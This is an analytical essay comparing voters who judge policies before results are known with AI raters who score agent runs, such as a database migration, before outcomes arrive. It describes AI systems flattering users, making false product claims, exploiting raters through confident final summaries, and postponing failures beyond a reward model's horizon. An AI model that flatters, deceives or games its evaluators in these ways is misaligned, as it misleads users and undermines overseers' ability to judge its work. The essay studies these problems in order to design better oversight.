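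The pilot ran long enough to measure enrolment but not to show whether the children would earn more as adults. By the time they started work, the comparison villages had also been receiving payments for years. Keeping those villages out for longer would have shown more about the late effects, but it would have meant withholding help from poor families.

### What an expiry date can and can't do

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law, but the evidence may not be ready by then. In 1994, the US Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons and large ammunition magazines for ten years, and ordered a study of the ban's effects, due within 30 months. The ban exempted weapons and magazines that people already owned, so millions remained in circulation.

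In a later assessment for the government, published in 2004, Christopher Koper and his colleagues concluded that it was still too early to judge the ban's effect on gun crime, because the exemptions meant that any effect would appear only gradually. Congress let the ban lapse that September, at the end of its ten-year trial, before the main effects had time to appear.

A better timetable would depend on how long a law's effects are expected to take. If only 30% of the effect appears within ten years, an evaluation at that point would need about 11 times as much data as one measuring the full effect with the same reliability, because the data needed grows with the inverse square of the effect's size. Legislators could instead schedule an early check on whether officials are carrying out the law and a later one on whether it works.

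### When governments do invest for the long term

Some governments adopt policies with early costs and late benefits. In *Governing for the Long Term*, Alan Jacobs (2011) studied pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to find out when they do this. He concluded that politicians need to feel reasonably safe from punishment at the next election, expect the policy to bring real long-term benefits, and have the institutional capacity to overcome opposition from the groups that would bear its costs.

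In the late 1990s, Canada's federal and provincial governments agreed to raise pension contributions from 5.6% of covered earnings in 1996 to 9.9% by 2003, and to invest part of the money for future pensions. Because the governments acted together, no single party was easy to blame. The chief actuary reviews the plan every three years and projects its finances at least 75 years ahead, so officials receive regular warnings long before the money could run out.

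Jacobs's argument fits the earlier calculation, in which an electoral advantage made the good policy more attractive to an incumbent. It also helps explain why voters' short memories don't always prevent investment, since politicians who feel safe can invest anyway. But pension reforms in four countries are only a few cases, and pensions are easier to forecast than most policies because the people who will retire in 40 years are already alive.

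### Judging the reasoning or the result

Anyone who judges an official before the outcome is known must use other evidence, such as the quality of the official's reasoning. Psychologists call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability, which depends on results.

In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know, and which is well informed and cares about both accuracy and how they reached their decision. When people know the audience's views, they tend to move towards them, much like Prat's experts. Several experiments also found that holding people accountable for outcomes made their judgement worse, for example by leading them to defend a failing investment.

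Most of those experiments were short, so people had little chance to learn from their results. Tetlock and colleagues later ran a much longer test, reported in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017). They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to process accountability (being judged on their reasoning), outcome accountability (being judged on their accuracy), a mixture of the two, or neither. Accountable forecasters did better than the others. Those under outcome accountability did better than those under process accountability, and the gap grew over time. But people under process accountability shared more useful knowledge, which helped others who read their explanations. The mixture produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone and better sharing than outcome accountability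 alone.

The number of results probably explains much of the difference between this study and the earlier ones. Suppose one forecaster is right 60% of the time and another 50%. After one independent forecast each, the better forecaster is ahead only 30% of the time and behind 20%. After 100 each, the better one is ahead about 91% of the time. Outcomes are a good basis for judgement when many of them arrive quickly, as in the tournament. A governor who builds two flood walls may leave office before either has faced a storm, so voters would learn more from engineers who had examined the plans.

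## Where does the comparison between voters and AI raters hold, and where does it fail?

A rater who scores the billing migration before the quarterly refunds run is in much the same position as a voter who judges a flood wall before a storm. Researchers have compared AI training with politics before, though mostly to answer other questions. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) treats elections and reinforcement learning from human feedback as two ways of finding out what people want. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, uses voting theory to argue that no single voting rule can align an AI system with everyone's preferences. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes alignment as a principal-agent problem, economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests.

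Even if raters and voters both misjudge late results, they may do so for different reasons. The evidence comes from separate studies of the two groups, so any likeness between them still needs testing.

### Pandering and flattery

A chatbot that agrees with a user's mistake, although its sources give the right answer, is pandering much as a politician does. In both cases, the judge gives the reward before learning the result. *Epistemic Traps* (2026), which models flattery mathematically, states the condition for it as

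P(approval | agreeing answer) > P(approval | honest answer).

Whenever this holds, training on approval favours agreement.

Developers, unlike countries, can choose how often raters see the results before judging. Suppose a user's belief is 70% likely to be wrong. Raters who don't know the outcome approve 60% of answers that agree with the user and 40% of answers that correct them, while raters who know it approve whichever answer was right. If a share q of the ratings comes from raters who know the outcome, average approval is 0.6(1 − q) + 0.3q for agreeing and 0.4(1 − q) + 0.7q for correcting. Correcting the user earns more approval than agreeing once q is above one third. In the earlier election example, q had to exceed 71% because voters who hadn't seen the result gave no credit for an unpopular choice. Showing raters the outcome works only if the AI can't tell which answers raters will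 check later. Otherwise, it could flatter people in all the other conversations.

A politician with a large lead can be honest and still win, but an AI may never have such a lead. Group-relative training scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task, so even a small gain in approval from flattery raises an attempt's score.

A pandering politician takes voters' beliefs as given, whereas a shopping chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained created a belief by claiming that television B had 8K resolution. This claim is closer to a false campaign advertisement. Flattery therefore has the same cause as pandering, but false claims about the future share only part of that cause.

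### The last year and the last page

Voters judge a four-year term mostly by its final year, and raters may judge a 60-step run mostly by its closing summary. The evidence is much stronger for voters, because the claim about raters is a conjecture based on research into pain and into people's trust in robots.

The causes may also differ. Healy and Lenz think that voters rely on the last year because they rarely see total growth. A rater often has the whole log but neglects most of it because reading takes time. The ending deserves more weight when judging a database migration than when judging an economic record. A percentage point of growth makes a country as much richer in the first year as in the fourth. In a migration, the client keeps only the final database, so a mistake at step 8 that the agent repairs at step 50 may do no harm.

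Researchers could test raters by showing them identical runs with different closing summaries, all accurate but some more confident than others. If the ratings differed, raters would be responding to the summary rather than the work. An AI could exploit this far more easily than a government can, since writing a good final paragraph takes much less effort than producing a good final year. In Healy and Lenz's experiments, showing voters total economic growth over the full term corrected their bias. A similar aid for raters might list every action in the run that is hard to undo.

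### Who gets the blame

When several people or steps cause a result together, voters and raters both need a rule for assigning blame.

Researchers who study failures in groups of AI agents use different rules for assigning blame. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. In the version of the billing migration with three faulty steps, that is step 8. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead blames a later checker that was explicitly assigned to catch the mistake and missed it. If a second agent had to review the migration and approved it, the reviewer would be at fault. Developers can use the first rule to reduce mistakes and the second to improve checks. Public transport users similarly needed to know whose job it was to run the trains before they blamed the government for delays.

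Voters have an easier task than AI raters, because a vote only keeps or removes a politician, while training has to make particular actions more or less likely. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested several automatic methods on logs of failed runs, and all were markedly worse at identifying the faulty step than at identifying the responsible agent.

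But unlike voters, who cannot rerun a recession under a different president, developers can replay an agent's run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose again at one step, reruns what follows and measures how the outcomes change. When steps interact, it uses Shapley values, which average each step's effect over every possible order of adding the steps. In the billing example, undoing any one of the three faults prevents the wrong refunds, so testing them one at a time would assign each fault 100% of the blame. The Shapley calculation instead adds the faults one by one in all six possible orders. The failure appears only when the last fault is added, and each fault comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the blame.

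The researchers checked this method only on artificial cases with known answers. Developers also can't replay the three months in which the client's staff and suppliers changed the refund program.

Party loyalty affects how voters assign blame, and automated judges show a bias that looks similar. Research cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that these judges favour text from models related to them by training data or lineage. The cause is probably different, though. Another study it cites found that judges seem to prefer their own writing because it is predictable to them, and that they favour other predictable text too.

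### Forecasts that stand in for results

A delayed reward model and a central bank with an inflation target both use a forecast because the real result takes too long to arrive. But others judge the central bank by a forecast it writes itself, so it is more like an AI agent that grades its own work. A delayed reward model is more like a budget office, which predicts the effects of other people's decisions.

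Budget offices estimate a law's effects over a fixed period, and legislators can design laws around that period, as the US Congress did with its 2001 tax cuts. Delayed reward models probably share this weakness, because an agent could earn a better score by postponing failures until after the period that its reward model considers.

A central bank, however, makes only a handful of interest-rate decisions a year, while an AI system may try millions of actions against the same reward model during training and learn to repeat those that score well. A forecast accurate enough for setting interest rates may therefore be too easy to exploit in training.

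### Would watching every step make an AI conform?

Prat showed that fund managers may ignore their own research if investors can see what they buy. Step-by-step supervision of AI agents could have the same drawback. For example, an agent might find signs that the client still uses an odd-looking database field, but delete the field anyway because raters think a tidy database shows skill. Whether this would happen for Prat's reasons depends on how well his assumptions fit AI training.

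| Feature of Prat's model | Does it apply to an AI in training? |
|---|---|
| The agent knows something that the judge doesn't | Often, since the agent may have read more of the code and data |
| The agent gains by seeming able | Only indirectly, since training rewards actions and not a reputation |
| One kind of choice makes the agent look much more able | This depends on the task and on what raters admire |
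| Pay can't depend on current results | No, as long as the results arrive in time |
| The judge finds it hard to ignore what the agent did | No, since developers can leave the steps out of the reward |

The assumption about pay matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a manager whose research advises against buying would have a 56% chance, on average, of seeming good after buying anyway and 33% after not buying. But buying would be the right decision only 33% of the time, and not buying 67%. Suppose a share w of the manager's reward depended on being right. Following the research would then pay if

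w × (0.67 − 0.33) ≥ (1 − w) × (0.56 − 0.33),

which means that w must be at least about 40%. Developers could therefore watch and score every step without causing this kind of conformity, provided that enough of the reward depended on results. They should count results by the damage done rather than simply as right or wrong, because Fox and Van Weelden's expert could otherwise neglect unlikely disasters. For the billing migration, though, the results come too late, so developers would have to rely on step scores in exactly the kind of case where Prat's warning matters most.

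Developers can also read every step an AI takes to look for dangerous behaviour while training it only on the outcome, whereas investors who have seen a trade will naturally use it to judge the manager.

An AI may become conformist even without a reputation to protect, because training copies whatever raters prefer. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that human preference data favours familiar text, which may partly explain why trained models' writing varies so little. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), models that score steps often give high marks to steps that are plausible but wrong. One reason is that even failed solutions usually contain many correct steps before the first serious error, so their training data contains more good examples than bad ones. David Silver and Richard Sutton, quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), also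 argue that an agent that relies on human judgement of its actions can't discover better strategies that people undervalue.

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) tested the use of step scores in training on maths problems with images. The researchers added the scores to the reward for a right final answer, either as an average or separately for each step. Both methods produced lower test results than rewarding final answers alone, and the model's solutions became shorter. The researchers think the scorer had learned to give later steps low marks, because steps after a mistake rarely lead to the right answer. The model then learned to take fewer steps. Its shorter solutions resemble conformity, but they were caused by a flaw in the scorer.

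Using step scores only to detect sudden drops in confidence gave better results. A wrong answer earned 0. A right answer earned 1, or 0.5 if any step scored at least 30% lower than the step before it. For example, a correct solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.5 would earn 0.5, because the last score is 41% lower than the one before. Average performance rose by 6.8%, compared with 3.1% when the reward depended only on final answers. This suggests that step scores work best alongside a reliable check of the result. But a program had labelled the steps, so the experiment doesn't show how well human ratings would work.

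### Changing a system instead of replacing it

A vote can remove politicians or make them fear removal, whereas training changes the AI itself. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) similarly distinguishes delegating a task to an agent from giving an agent its goals. Theories of delegation may fit AI badly for other reasons. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that fines and social disapproval may not work on AI agents, and *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that the classic delegation models assume people know an agent's bias.

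In Ashworth and colleagues' hurricane example, voters could use what happened in a storm to judge which governor was likely to do better next time. In training, however, a lucky result makes the model more likely to repeat the action that preceded it, even if that action was a bad bet. The voters' reasoning is therefore more useful to developers when they choose which version of a model to release than when they train it.

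Most voters also live under the government they elect, so they eventually experience its results, even if they misunderstand the causes. A paid rater may never hear about the failed refunds, and the customers waiting for their money don't rate the migration. But one vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to judge carefully, while developers can give raters a reason. For example, developers could pay a bonus three months later to raters whose scores matched how the migrations turned out.

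Voters' independent mistakes partly cancel. If 1,001 voters each have a 52% chance of choosing the better candidate, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if a shared mistake lowers each voter's chance to 48%, the majority will be wrong about 90% of the time. Giving the last year too much weight is a shared mistake, so it won't cancel.

A reward model also averages out raters' random slips but keeps their shared errors, which training then applies to every run. The reward model can even make those errors worse. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), superficial features of answers correlated on average at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models but at −0.12 with those of people. The researchers traced this gap partly to an imbalance in the training data between the answers people had chosen and those they had rejected.

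### Independent evaluators and later reviews

An audit office tells voters things they couldn't easily find out, and independent evaluators could do the same for AI developers. Maskin and Tirole's argument for unelected officials suggests that these evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they evaluate. If the company can decline to renew a critical evaluator's contract, the evaluator has a reason to pander. Evaluators would therefore need secure funding, along with access to complete logs and permission to publish their findings. They could audit finished jobs chosen at random, as Brazil's government did with municipalities, so that nobody could prepare for a particular inspection.

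A later review would need to be timed to fit the expected delay. In the earlier example, 20% of migrations eventually failed, after 90 days on average. A review of 300 random migrations would find about 17 failures if done after 30 days and about 52 if done after 180 days. Developers would have to keep the logs and record which version of the AI did each job, and clients would have to let reviewers back into their systems. By then, a newer version would probably be in use, so the findings would be most useful for correcting the reward model and the raters' instructions.

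### Pooling reports from the people affected

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting reports from people who think an AI system has harmed them. An administrator looks for patterns in these reports, and some patterns trigger action, such as withdrawing a new version. People who don't use the system themselves can also report, such as a chatbot user's family or patients whose doctor uses AI to write medical notes.

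Dai and colleagues also compare this with democracy. Most proposals for "democratic" AI resemble an election, because they ask the public before a system's release what it should be like. Dai and colleagues argue that the consent of the governed is a continuing process, so people must also be able to object after release.

Pooling reports can reveal problems that individual reports don't. The US system for reporting vaccine side effects looks for ones that appear more often than expected. Its reports helped show that the increased risk of heart inflammation from Covid-19 vaccines was mainly among younger men. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, passes each complaint to the company concerned. Academics have found worrying patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from them.

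Social media pools complaints too, but it favours problems that are easy to share. Examples of GPT-4o's flattery spread widely on Twitter, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Reddit users described severe delusions that had developed over weeks of using ChatGPT, but these reports didn't lead to a comparable public response. Dai and colleagues suspect that Reddit's emphasis on individual stories was one reason, although the problem was also harder to fix. Immediate ratings are most likely to miss slow harms like these.

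The number of reports can be misleading, because

reports = people harmed × chance that a harmed person reports it.

If 30% of harmed people in one group report it and only 10% in another, equal harm will produce three times as many reports from the first group. An earlier method by Dai and colleagues assumes a limit on how much reporting rates can differ. If that limit is a factor of three, only a more than threefold difference in reports is evidence of unequal harm. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to new reports every week, would give at least one false alarm in 93% of years. The method therefore uses a test that controls this risk across all the checks.

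Who runs the reporting system also matters. An AI company can investigate quickly and change its model, but it can also ignore or hide the findings. An outside organisation can put public or legal pressure on the company, but it has little information beyond the reports and may run out of money. A large customer, such as a hospital, can influence both the supplier and how its own staff use the AI. In a first analysis of one hospital system's reports on note-writing software, Dai and colleagues found errors that might affect patients' safety. They knew of no public reporting system for AI in mainstream use that met their definition.

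In the billing case, customers would complain to the client about their missing refunds without knowing that an AI agent had moved the database. The client would need to record which agent did the work and pass the complaints to the agent's developer. With reports from enough clients, the developer might notice that refunds failed unusually often after this agent's migrations, but someone would still have to trace the failures to step 8.
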